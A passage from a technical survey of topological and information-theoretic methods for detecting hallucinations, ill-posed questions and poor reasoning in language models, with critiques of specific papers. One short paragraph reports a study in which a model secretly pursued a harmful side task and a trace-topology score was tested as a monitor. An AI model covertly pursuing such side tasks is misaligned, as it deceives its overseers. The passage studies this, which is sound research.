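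The table gives the AUROC of TOHA first, then that of SelfCheckGPT, which generates more responses (20 here) and checks whether they agree with the original. MS MARCO has long answers to search questions, SQuAD has questions about a passage, and XSum has one-sentence summaries.

| Model | MS MARCO | News summaries | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.76; 0.67 | 0.60; 0.59 | 0.89; 0.93 | 0.96; 0.83 | 0.66; 0.71 |
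| Llama 2 7B | 0.65; 0.60 | 0.56; 0.60 | 0.90; 0.77 | 0.87; 0.78 | 0.68; 0.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67; 0.61 | 0.56; 0.60 | 0.92; 0.88 | 0.88; 0.75 | 0.66; 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | none | 0.84; 0.95 | 0.87; 0.78 | 0.65; 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | none | 0.79; 0.75 | 0.77; 0.77 | 0.69; 0.72 |

TOHA does better in 13 of the 21 comparisons and worse in 7, but on the two newest models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, it does better in only two of six. In a timing test on 16 examples, however, it was about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT with a single extra response. The paper's main tables favour TOHA because SelfCheckGPT uses only one extra response in them, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, uses only five. A fairer comparison, on Llama 2 13B, was with a linear classifier trained on the same number of labelled responses. TOHA did better on all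 five data sets, though only by 0.01 on the news summaries.

The high figures for CoQA and SQuAD are partly due to how Bazarova and colleagues chose the answers. They counted an answer as supported only if it matched a reference answer exactly, and as a hallucination only if it had little overlap with the references and GPT-4o confirmed the error. This leaves out the answers in between, which are probably the hardest to judge. Exact matches are also likely to be phrases copied from the passage, which suits a detector that relies on copying heads.

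On news summaries, TOHA was barely better than chance. A long summary may contain only a few false words, and averaging over all its tokens weakens the signal. SelfCheckGPT also did poorly on these summaries, scoring 0.59 or 0.60.

Bazarova and colleagues also chose heads on one data set and tested them on another, using Mistral 7B. The switch made no statistically significant difference on the two summary data sets. But TOHA scored only 0.60 and 0.66 on them in the first place, and five runs are too few to detect a small loss. The heads differ between models, so each new model requires a new search for them.

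### Does the spanning tree matter?

Bazarova and colleagues compared their score with simpler features by training a classifier on each, using every attention head in the model. On CoQA, their score gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Mistral 7B and 0.96 for Llama 2 7B. The best of six alternatives, which included the entropy of the attention weights and ordinary barcode summaries, reached 0.77 for Mistral and 0.70 for Llama. The gap was smaller on MS MARCO, where their score reached 0.86 for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for the best alternative.

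Ordinary barcode summaries of the whole graph did no better overall than the simple statistics. When Bazarova and colleagues replaced TOHA's score with the length of the whole graph's spanning tree, AUROC on CoQA fell from about 0.9 to between 0.60 and 0.75. TOHA's advantage therefore seems to come from isolating the link between response and prompt, not from topology in general.

An even simpler statistic might capture most of that link. It is one minus the largest weight a response token gives to any earlier token, summed over the response tokens. In the example this is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the same total as TOHA. The two can differ when a later token connects an earlier one to the prompt. If r₁ gives the prompt only 0.1, while r₂ gives 0.5 to p₁ and 0.5 to r₁, the simple statistic is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, but the shortest tree connects r₁ to the prompt through r₂ and has a length of 0.5 + 0.5 =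 1.0. Bazarova and colleagues didn't test this statistic, so their results don't show whether the tree improves on it.

### Attention received and attention kept

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) presents LapEigvals, which uses the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian instead of persistent homology. The Laplacian is a matrix that researchers often use to study how well a graph is connected. Here it is D − A, where A is the table of attention weights and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the average weight each token receives from itself and later tokens.

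This matrix has zeros above its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and finding them doesn't take the large amount of computation that eigenvalues usually require. Each one is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. In the example, r₁ receives 0.2 from itself and 0.6 from r₂, which averages 0.4, and subtracting its own 0.2 leaves 0.2. The values for p₁, p₂ and r₂ are −0.4, −0.17 and 0.

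Binkowski and colleagues take up to 100 of the largest values from every head, compress them to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, and train a logistic regression on these. This method needs far more labels than TOHA. They used three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5, and six question-answering data sets with 817 to 10,000 questions each. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers.

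AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, and LapEigvals did best in 14 of 18 combinations of model and data set. The three baselines use only each token's attention to itself, so the results mainly show that the attention a token receives adds information. For Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, LapEigvals raised AUROC from 0.843 to 0.889. The figures are slightly inflated because Binkowski and colleagues tried several numbers of eigenvalues and reported the best result.

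A classifier trained on one data set did worse on others, by about as much as the baselines did. It also cannot transfer to a model with a different number of layers or heads.

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) looks for bottlenecks, places where information from many tokens has to pass through one. It uses Forman-Ricci curvature, a number for each edge that tends to be low when the edge is a bottleneck. In the last layer of all four models studied, most heads had lower curvature for hallucinated responses.

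The curvature is slow to compute on long texts, so their detector uses other features instead. For each edge, it adds up the attention on the edges leaving the two tokens, and it keeps the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of these sums for each head. It also uses the entropy of each head's attention weights. They justify this by noting that evenly spread attention maximises the entropy and minimises the penalty term in the curvature formula. This suggests that the entropy and the penalty tend to move in opposite directions, but doesn't make them interchangeable.

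Jalilifard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these features for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. They used two question sets, NQ-Open and TruthfulQA, and two sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. In 13 of the 16 combinations, it beat both LapEigvals and EigenScore, a method that compares the activations of several sampled answers. Its average lead over the better of the two was only 1.3 percentage points, and the researchers ran EigenScore without the reworded prompts it normally uses.

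Hallucinated responses also showed opposite attention patterns in different models. Attention was more spread out in Llama and Mistral, while tokens attended more to themselves in Phi-4 and Qwen. A rule learned from one model could therefore misclassify responses from another.

### Loops that last through the layers

*HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) examines how attention changes from layer to layer. The method averages the heads in each layer, keeps the strongest 10% of the weights as edges of a graph, and uses zigzag persistence to follow loops through the layers. It discards loops that last fewer than five layers and summarises the rest. Of the summaries tested, a heat map of the layers where loops start and end worked best. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then uses the summary to predict whether the response is false.

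On FAVA, a set of passages in which people had marked the errors, the heat maps gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B. An earlier attention score reached 0.68 to 0.72. But the heat map figures are the best of several runs, and the average over five runs was about 0.79. The earlier score also needs no training on labelled examples, and Samaga and colleagues took its results from the paper that introduced it.

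LapEigvals is a fairer comparison because it also uses a trained classifier. On NQ-Open, LapEigvals scored 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 for Llama 3.2 3B, while HalluZig's heat maps averaged 0.68 and 0.67. On TruthfulQA, HalluZig scored higher for both models, with 0.66 against 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 against 0.54 for the 3B model. However, Samaga and colleagues report 711 answers in one class and 91 in the other, so a test set of one fifth of the answers contains only about 18 from the smaller class.

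The number of loops also depends heavily on the length of the text. These graphs have no filled triangles, so the number of loops is the number of edges minus the number of tokens plus the number of connected pieces. A connected graph of 100 tokens that keeps a tenth of its 4,950 possible edges has 396 loops, while one of 200 tokens that keeps the same fraction has 1,791. A longer passage is more likely to contain an error, so a classifier could do fairly well just by inferring the length. Samaga and colleagues report no baseline that uses length alone.

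The results do suggest that following loops across layers helps. Computing the topology of each layer separately lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed hallucinations and false alarms, by about 13%. A classifier trained on Vicuna also worked on Llama 3, and one trained on Llama 3 worked on Vicuna, beating the earlier attention score by 3% and 7%. Using only the first 70% of the layers gave nearly the same F1 score as using all of them. The main drawback is the computation needed to find persistence on long texts, although a faster algorithm exists for graphs.

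### The same detector, three different scores

Three of these papers tested LapEigvals on Llama 3.1 8B with the same two question sets, but reported very different AUROCs.

| Tested by | Judge that labelled the answers | Temperature | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binkowski and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Samaga and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
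| Jalilifard and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The figures for TruthfulQA differ by 0.24, far more than the improvement any of these papers reports over the strongest trained competing detector. Samaga and colleagues attribute their low figure mainly to the uneven classes and also mention the different temperature. A small advantage for a new detector is therefore weak evidence that it is better, unless the advantage holds across several ways of generating and labelling the answers.

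The labels are also questionable. The judge in the HalluZig experiments was told to count an answer as a hallucination if it added facts missing from the reference answer, even though such facts could be true. When Jalilifard and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand, GPT-4's labels were right in 87% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

### Support, uncertainty or truth

Of the three things a detector might measure, TOHA comes closest to measuring support from a source, so it could give a good score to a response that repeats an error in the retrieved document and a bad score to a true statement from the model's own knowledge. TOHA also doesn't account for which part of the prompt a token attends to, so attention to an irrelevant word counts as much as attention to the evidence.

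TOHA would score a response as perfectly tied to its prompt if all the response's attention went to the prompt's first token. This could matter in practice, because Bazarova and colleagues found that hallucinated responses often attend strongly to that token in the heads TOHA selects. Copying heads tend to attend to it when there is nothing to copy.

NQ-Open, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA provide no source document, so detectors that work on them must use some other signal, possibly the model's uncertainty or the difficulty of the question. A question about an obscure person might change the attention pattern before the model starts to answer, and such questions probably get more false answers. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would remove the effect of question difficulty.

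TruthfulQA should be hard for a detector of uncertainty, because a model may confidently answer its questions with popular misconceptions. The scores in the table above are too inconsistent to show whether it is. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their features cannot distinguish a bottleneck from missing knowledge, or from harmless attention to punctuation and the first tokens.

HalluZig's results also suggest that some of the signal lies in the text, since the classifier did not need attention from the model that made the errors. On summaries from the RAGTruth data set written by Llama 2 7B, the best run gave an AUROC of 0.73 using that model's attention. Attention from Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which only read the finished summaries, gave 0.73 and 0.74.

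### Questions without a single answer

A model can also give an unreliable answer because the question is ill-posed, meaning ambiguous, contradictory or missing a detail such as a date. In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such questions before the model starts to answer. They take the activations of the question's tokens in one layer, reduce their dimension, and compute persistent homology on the resulting point cloud.

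Seven numbers summarise the barcode. Three describe H₀: the average bar length, the persistence entropy, and the share of the total length in the five longest bars. The other four describe H₁: the total bar length and the length of the longest bar, both relative to the width of the cloud, the persistence entropy, and whether there are any loops.

Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on these numbers for eight models and evaluated them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. On AmbigQA, where the task is to tell ill-posed questions from well-posed ones, the average macro-F1 was 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for the strongest baselines. On CLAMBER, which has nine classes, it was 39.4% compared with 36.6%. These gains are modest, though the classifiers used only seven numbers as input.

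The paper also proves that two of the seven numbers can separate well-posed from ill-posed questions. But the proof assumes that the tokens of ill-posed questions form more separated groups or more persistent loops, which only experiments can establish.

Jiang and colleagues then used the topological measurements to steer the models. For each question, they selected training questions with similar topology, including some where the model had recognised the problem and others where it had simply answered. They averaged the activations of each group, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it read the question and wrote its response. Across four combinations of model and data set, this raised the average abstention rate from 27.4% to 51.2%.

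This intervention shows that changing the activations can make a model abstain more often. It doesn't show that the topology causes abstention, because the topology only determines which examples the researchers use. To measure the topology's contribution, they would have to compare these examples with ones chosen at random or by ordinary similarity between activations. More abstention makes a model more reliable only if the model still answers well-posed questions, and abstaining more often doesn't prevent false answers to those questions.

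## The shape of written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to hundreds of sentences. Anyone who has the trace can measure its shape, without the access to the model's internals that attention-based detectors need.

Researchers have built shapes from traces in two main ways. One turns each step of the reasoning into a vector, so that the whole trace becomes a point cloud or a path. The other uses no vectors and simply joins words that appear in the same sentence. (Information theory offers further options, such as the entropy along a trace or a decomposition of the information in its steps.)

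None of these methods checks whether the reasoning is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that nobody can check natural-language traces mechanically, so researchers rarely test their validity directly. They compare the shape of the reasoning with a substitute for validity, such as the final answer, an expert's solution or the model's general capability.

### Steps as points

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight models solve 180 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. (This is a different group from the Tan and colleagues who tested fractal dimensions.) They split each trace into steps and fed the steps to a sentence encoder, a separate network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. They built a Vietoris-Rips filtration from the cosine distances between these vectors and summarised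 the H₀ and H₁ bars in 28 features, including the number of bars, their average length and their entropy.

To score a trace's quality, they compared it with an expert's solution using the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find matching stretches in two genetic sequences. The algorithm pairs steps of the trace with steps of the solution in order. It can skip steps in either one, with a penalty for skipping. The score is the average similarity of the paired steps.

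Linear regressions, fitted separately for each model, explained an average of 23.6% of the variation in this score from the topological features. Six graph measures computed from the same vectors explained 6.4%. But a regression with more features always fits better by chance. The 28 features contain some exact duplicates, which leaves 25 that count, and with 180 traces, 25 features unrelated to the score would still explain about 25/179, or 14%, of its variation. Adjusted R squared corrects for this:

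adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of traces and k is the number of features. After the adjustment, the averages are 0.112 for topology and 0.032 for the graph measures. Topology still does better for seven of the eight models, but it explains little.

Topology explains even less when one regression covers all 1,440 traces, with an R squared of 0.085 (0.069 adjusted), compared with 0.034 (0.030 adjusted) for the graph measures. The features may relate to the score differently in different models, in which case a rule learned from one model would be of little use for another. All these figures describe the traces used to fit the regressions, so they don't show how well the features would predict the scores of new traces.

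Another problem is that the same encoder produces both the point clouds and the scores. If a model phrases all its steps so similarly that the encoder places them close together, the H₀ bars become shorter and the similarity to the expert's steps may change too, even though the reasoning is the same. Using a second encoder for the score, or having people grade the traces, would remove this link. Because the score measures resemblance to an expert's solution, a correct but unusual proof could also score poorly.

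Tan and colleagues suggest that good traces keep to a coherent main line, with short, varied checks and no large detours late in the trace. But they warn that a different encoder, distance measure or way of splitting the text can create or remove loops without any change in the logic. It seems unlikely that the features predicted the score just by measuring length. The number of H₀ bars depends directly on the number of steps, but the group of features that includes this number had no significant effect in the regression on all the traces.

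### Exploration and the final path

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, used the same sentence encoder to compare three ways of prompting a model. In chain of thought, the model writes a single chain of steps. In tree of thoughts, it tries several branches and can go back to an earlier one. Graph of thoughts also lets it merge branches.

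With GPT-4o-mini on MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 47.5% for chains to 61.7% for trees and 65.7% for graphs, and the average number of H₁ loops rose from 0.12 to 0.25 and 0.56. The pattern did not hold for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, where chains had far fewer loops than the other two methods but the highest accuracy (54.5%, against 51.7% for trees and 52.9% for graphs).

The measurement method may also create some of the loops. Li and colleagues adjust each step's vector to reflect its position, using a different formula for each kind of prompt. They shift steps in a chain along a smooth curve, and give steps in a graph coordinates computed from the graph's connections. Comparing loops between chains and graphs therefore partly compares the formulas. Accuracy rose with the number of loops, but the length of the text and the time taken predicted accuracy better.

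Li and colleagues found the reverse of these correlations when they looked only at the final path, the steps that lead to the answer. Higher accuracy went with shorter paths and fewer loops. They conclude that good reasoning explores broadly and then settles on a simple line of argument. This is plausible, but hard problems could produce the same reversal, because they need longer solutions and models get them wrong more often. The final path is also only part of the full exploration, so it would usually contain fewer loops whether or not the answer was right.

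*Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (2026) also links loops to correct answers. Across eight benchmarks, total correctness and H₁ persistence had a rank correlation of 0.349, and persistence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74. AUROCs on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.70 to 0.78. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of prompting methods, but the AUROC uses persistence alone, so it doesn't show whether trace length would predict correctness just as well.

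### Paths that return

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, studied exploration by tracking the model's own activations as it writes, instead of using a sentence encoder. They averaged the activations of the tokens in each line of the trace, usually in a layer 90% of the way through the network, and sorted all these averages into 200 clusters. Each cluster is a node of a "reasoning graph", and an arrow joins two nodes when a line in one is followed by a line in the other. Some nodes correspond to a type of calculation, such as addition, and one collects lines in which the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders.

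A cycle in this graph is a return to an earlier node, not counting steps that stay at the same node. A path that goes from A to B and back to A has a cycle, although it has no hole in the sense of homology. Each pair of nodes that the path connects has a shortest route, and the diameter is the length of the longest of these routes. Minegishi and colleagues also computed a small-world index, which is high when nodes form tight clusters but short routes still connect them.

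A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 had about five cycles per problem, far more than the original model, as well as larger diameters and a higher small-world index. Among four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the largest was the most accurate and had the largest diameter.

Reasoning models write longer traces, however, and longer traces return to earlier nodes more often by chance. If each line landed on one of 200 nodes at random, a 10-line trace would return to an earlier node about one time in six, and a 50-line trace almost always would. Minegishi and colleagues built their graphs from whole traces, so an unknown part of the difference comes from length.

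Returning isn't always useful either. The 14-billion-parameter model had cycles on every problem in AIME 2024, but it was less accurate than the 32-billion one, which didn't have cycles on every problem. Minegishi and colleagues found that the smaller model sometimes switched between languages and repeated itself. They suggest that redundant cycles correspond to overthinking, in which a model reasons longer than it needs to, and that very large diameters may correspond to underthinking, in which it jumps between ideas without following them up. If so, neither a higher nor a lower value is always better for either measure.

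They also fine-tuned a model on two versions of a set of 1,000 worked solutions. The improved version gave larger diameters, and in earlier tests it had also given higher accuracy on AIME 2024, 56.7% compared with 50.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The experiment doesn't show that a larger diameter improves reasoning, because the researchers changed the training examples rather than the diameter itself.

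Other researchers have tried to recover the logic of a trace by drawing an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) reports that most traces are linear with occasional branches, and that branches seldom merge again. A loop in an argument requires branches that merge, so many of the loops in point clouds probably reflect similar wording rather than logic. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains a network to predict correct answers from such graphs, and finds that longer traces contain more checking and exploration but are often less efficient.

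### Words that share a sentence

In *Reasoning is topologically simple*, Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026) build a topological space directly from the words of a text, without a sentence encoder. Each word is a point, and the words of a sentence form a simplex, so a three-word sentence is a filled triangle. The filtration adds sentences in the order they appear, so the length of a bar in the barcode is the number of sentences a loop lasts, rather than a range of distances. Earlier researchers applied similar constructions to mathematics papers and textbooks, and suggested that long-lasting holes mark gaps in knowledge.

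Kapulkin and Kershaw give an example about odd and even numbers. The table follows three of its words.

| Sentence | Words it joins | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First we square an odd integer. | odd, square | none |
| 2. Every square has remainder zero or one when divided by four. | square, remainder | none |
| 3. An odd number leaves a remainder of either one or three. | odd, remainder | opens |
| 4. Therefore the odd square must have remainder 1. | odd, square, remainder | closes |

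After sentence 3, each pair of words has appeared together but all three have not, so the edges form an empty triangle. Sentence 4 combines the three ideas and fills the triangle, so the loop has a bar from 3 to 4, of length 1. Kapulkin and Kershaw expect good reasoning to combine related ideas in this way, leaving fewer loops open and closing them sooner.

The measure can also miss errors and change with harmless rewording. In the example, the loop would still close if sentence 4 wrongly gave the remainder as 3. Changing "the odd square" to "odd squares" would keep the sentence correct but leave the loop open, because the method treats "square" and "squares" as different words. The method counts a loop still open at the end of a text as closing one sentence later, so this loop's length would be 2 instead of 1.

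Before building the filtration, Kapulkin and Kershaw use a standard list to remove common words such as "the" and "is". This is essential because a word that appeared in every sentence would fill every loop. But the list leaves in words such as "wait" and "now", which some models use constantly, and nobody has tested whether the results hold with a different list.

The measure is total H₁ persistence. It depends on the length of the text and the size of its vocabulary, so Kapulkin and Kershaw compare each text with 200 shuffled versions of itself. Each version keeps the text's words and sentence lengths but puts both in random order. The score is the text's total divided by the average total of the shuffled versions. A text with a total of 120 whose shuffled versions average 300 scores 0.4. A score below 1 means that the text is simpler than its shuffled versions are on average.

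A low score doesn't necessarily come from good reasoning. A trace that repeated one sentence a hundred times would never open a loop and would score 0, the lowest possible value. The score may also partly measure how well a text stays on topic, because in most texts a word appears several times in one passage and then hardly at all, and shuffling spreads those appearances throughout the text. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that the vocabulary of a correct trace tends to stabilise as the model approaches a solution. This could lower the score even if the model never combined ideas in the way Kapulkin and Kershaw describe.

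### Books and research papers

Kapulkin and Kershaw first compared four kinds of books and stories, using 24 texts of each kind, each cut to 300 sentences. They then paired each of 135 mathematics papers written by AI, from a collection OpenAI released in October 2026, with a paper by human mathematicians. They cut both papers in each pair to the same number of sentences.

| Texts | Median score | Middle half of the scores |
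|---|---|---|
| Mathematics books | 0.537 | 0.482–0.626 |
| Philosophy books | 0.674 | 0.617–0.754 |
| History books | 0.730 | 0.681–0.811 |
| Short stories | 0.872 | 0.816–0.889 |
| Mathematics papers by people | 0.583 | 0.529–0.625 |
| Mathematics papers by OpenAI's system | 0.722 | 0.674–0.759 |

The order of the four genres fits the hypothesis that reasoning is simpler than other prose. A random mathematics book scores lower than a random history book 93% of the time, while a random philosophy book does so only 67% of the time. But genres differ in more than the amount of reasoning. Mathematicians reuse a small set of defined terms, while storytellers move between places and characters and avoid repeating words.

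The human paper was simpler in 126 of the 135 pairs. Kapulkin and Kershaw suggest that people present a more refined form of their reasoning, which would fit complaints that the AI papers are hard to read. They acknowledge that writing style could also explain the result. All the AI papers come from one company, so one stylistic habit could affect nearly every pair. The human papers had also gone through journal review and editing.

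The pairing was also loose. Kapulkin and Kershaw had a language model choose a human paper in the same field for each AI paper. It matched a paper on edit distance, which measures how different two strings of symbols are, with one on knots that also had the word "distortion" in its title.

The AI papers have almost the same median score as the history books, even though research papers in mathematics consist largely of proofs. The texts differ in length, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the score depends heavily on something other than how much reasoning a text contains. The comparison doesn't show whether the proofs are correct.

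### Does the score track capability?

For language models, Kapulkin and Kershaw used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general capability score from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

They collected traces from 48 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. The models' values on the capability index ranged from 136.2 to 157.4. They scored the first 100 sentences of each trace and gave each model the median score of its traces. More capable models tended to have simpler traces, with a rank correlation of −0.444 between the index and the score. Among 196 pairs of models from the same lab, the stronger model had simpler traces in 69%.

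With a correlation of −0.444, the models' ranking on one measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in their ranking on the other. Kimi K3 had the highest index value but the fourth most complex traces of the 48 models. The correlation is also weaker among the better models. Calculated from the published scores, it is about −0.2 for the 24 models with the highest index values and about −0.5 for the other 24. Both samples are small, but the measure seems least informative for the models that are hardest to tell apart on ordinary benchmarks.

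The same-lab result comes mainly from two labs. Qwen models account for 120 of the 196 pairs and DeepSeek models for 45, and the stronger model was simpler in about three-quarters of these pairs. The other six labs account for 31 pairs, and the stronger model was simpler in only 11 of them, including 2 of the 10 pairs among the five Kimi models.

Comparing models from one lab removes some differences in style, but it doesn't control for size or release date. A lab's stronger models are usually newer or larger, and its training methods change over time. Zhu's analysis of benchmark scores showed that release date can matter a great deal. Kapulkin and Kershaw control for neither size nor release date, so training practices that spread through the industry over the same period could produce the correlation.

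Their length rule may also distort the comparison. They discarded traces of fewer than 100 sentences, so easy problems that a model solves in a short trace drop out of its median, while a wordier model's median still includes them. For long traces, the score covers only the beginning, when the model may still be restating the problem and choosing an approach.

The published list also gives how many AIME problems each model solved. Across the 48 models, the rank correlation between this number and the score is only about −0.17. That is weak for a measure of reasoning quality, since the traces come from the same problems. However, 36 of the models solved at least 26 of the 30 problems, so there is little difference in accuracy to detect. Comparing right and wrong traces from the same model on the same problem would be more informative.

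Kapulkin and Kershaw also compared one model's traces on ordinary tasks with its traces when it was secretly pursuing a harmful side task. The honest traces were simpler in 19 of 26 tasks. However, nobody has yet tested how often the measure would wrongly flag a single honest run.

### Simple or exploratory?

Li and colleagues associate correct answers with more loops, while Kapulkin and Kershaw associate capable models with fewer. Much of this disagreement may arise because they measure different things. Li and colleagues count loops among all the steps a model explored, so trying more approaches can add to the count. Kapulkin and Kershaw count loops among words and compare the total with that of a shuffled text of the same length, which removes most of the effect of length.

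Suppose a model alternates between two approaches to a problem. Its first and third sentences use the words "number", "factor" and "product", and its second and fourth use "number", "remainder" and "four". In the graphs of Minegishi and colleagues, the path returns to earlier nodes and forms cycles, so the trace counts as exploratory. Kapulkin and Kershaw's construction turns the same trace into two solid triangles that meet at the word "number". These contain no loop, so by this measure the trace is as simple as possible.

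Li and colleagues' own results also support this, since the full exploration had more loops when the model did well and the final path had fewer. But a single written trace often mixes exploration with the final argument, so this doesn't settle the matter. *Beyond Scalars* (2026), which follows the geometry of traces, describes wrong traces that stall in "hesitation loops" and correct ones that move directly to a conclusion. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more cycles are better, even for measures based on steps.

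To find out whether the two kinds of simplicity are compatible, researchers could measure both on the same traces, keeping the problem and the length fixed, and see which one predicts a correct answer. They could go further and reward a model during training for closing its word loops, which might teach it to combine its ideas better or only to repeat itself.

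## The information bottleneck, from small networks to language models

Barcodes and word loops describe how activations or sentences are arranged. Information theory instead measures how much information a representation carries. Its best-known application to neural networks is the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps whatever helps to predict the target and discards the rest.

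### What the bottleneck trades off

Let X be the input, Y the target and Z a representation of the input, such as one layer's activation. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, call I(X;Z) the complexity of the representation and I(Y;Z) its expressivity. The aim is to reach a required expressivity with as little complexity as possible. The usual way to handle such a constraint is to multiply the constrained quantity by a number β, subtract it, and minimise the result:

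F = I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

β works as an exchange rate. One more bit about the target is worth having if it costs fewer than β bits of complexity. If β is 1 or less, the best Z ignores the input altogether, because a Z computed from X can't hold more information about Y than about X. As β grows, the best Z keeps more and more of what X reveals about Y.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, who introduced the method around 2000, showed that the best representation satisfies

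p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)])

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Each input x therefore tends to map to a value z with a similar distribution of targets, so inputs that predict the same targets are grouped together.

Suppose X is a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and Y is whether the number is even. Four possible representations are:

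| Representation Z | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Whether X is above 4 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Whether X is even | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| X itself | 3 bits | 1 bit |

The information plane is a graph that plots each representation as a point, with complexity on the horizontal axis and expressivity on the vertical axis. In this example, the achievable frontier rises diagonally from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then runs flat. "Whether X is even" is at the corner, (1, 1), because it contains all the relevant information and nothing else. X itself is two bits to the right. "Whether X is above 4" is directly below the corner because it is equally complex but contains no relevant information. Training a network moves each layer's point.

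### Fitting, then compressing

Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep networks approach the frontier as they learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea in 2017 on small networks, mostly with tanh units, that classified patterns of 12 binary inputs. There are only 4,096 such patterns, so they could use them all. They divided each unit's output range into 30 bins and used the combination of bins that a layer's outputs fell into as Z.

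Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input but kept what they had about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of computing each training step from a small sample of the examples. They argued that once the error is low, this noise dominates the steps and gradually erases irrelevant detail.

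The theory also offered an explanation of generalisation. A representation with I bits of information about the input distinguishes roughly 2ᴵ groups of inputs, and the network has to learn a label for each group. With n training examples, this suggests a generalisation gap of around √(2ᴵ/n), so discarding one bit would shrink the gap as much as doubling the training set.

### What the bins were counting

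Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 and found compression with tanh but not with ReLU. Either compression or good generalisation could occur without the other. Compression also appeared when every training step used all the examples, which removes the sampling noise that was supposed to cause it. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the networks did lose information about that part, but while fitting the labels rather than in a later phase.

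A single unit can show why the activation function matters. Let the input be −2, −1, 1 or 2, each equally likely, with the sign as the label. A tanh unit with a weight of 1 gives outputs of ±0.76 and ±0.96, which fall into four bins, so the binned estimate is 2 bits. If training raises the weight to 3, the outputs become about ±0.995 and ±1.000, which fall into only two bins, and the estimate drops to 1 bit. A ReLU unit maps both negative inputs to 0 and gives the two positive inputs different outputs, so the estimate is 1.5 bits at either weight.

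But the tanh unit hasn't lost any information. Its four outputs are still different numbers, so each one, read precisely, identifies its input. Goldfeld and colleagues made this objection rigorous in 2019. In a network without randomness, if the inputs come from a finite list and no two of them produce the same activation, I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the input throughout training. For continuous inputs, it is typically infinite. In either case it cannot show compression, so the curves in the earlier experiments must have come from the binning.

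Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that binned estimates measure clustering. The estimate falls when the activations of inputs from the same class gather closely enough to share bins. This clustering is a real change in the network, though not a loss of information, and it is close to what Naitzat and colleagues saw when the pieces of a class merged from layer to layer.

### Adding noise, and other replies

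One reply is to add random noise to each unit, which makes the information finite. Activations that are closer together than the noise then become hard to tell apart, so I(X;Z) can fall. Goldfeld and colleagues built networks of this kind, measured the information with an estimator whose error they could bound, and saw compression in some of them. The compression came from inputs of the same class clustering together. However, a penalty that kept the weight vectors nearly perpendicular to each other removed most of the compression without making the network generalise worse.

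Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell replied in 2019 using bins that adapt to the range of the activations. They found compression in some networks whose units don't saturate, though the amount varied widely between random initialisations. Only compression in the last layer correlated with generalisation. So Saxe and colleagues' result doesn't hold for ReLU networks in general, but the dispute greatly weakened the claim that compression explains generalisation.

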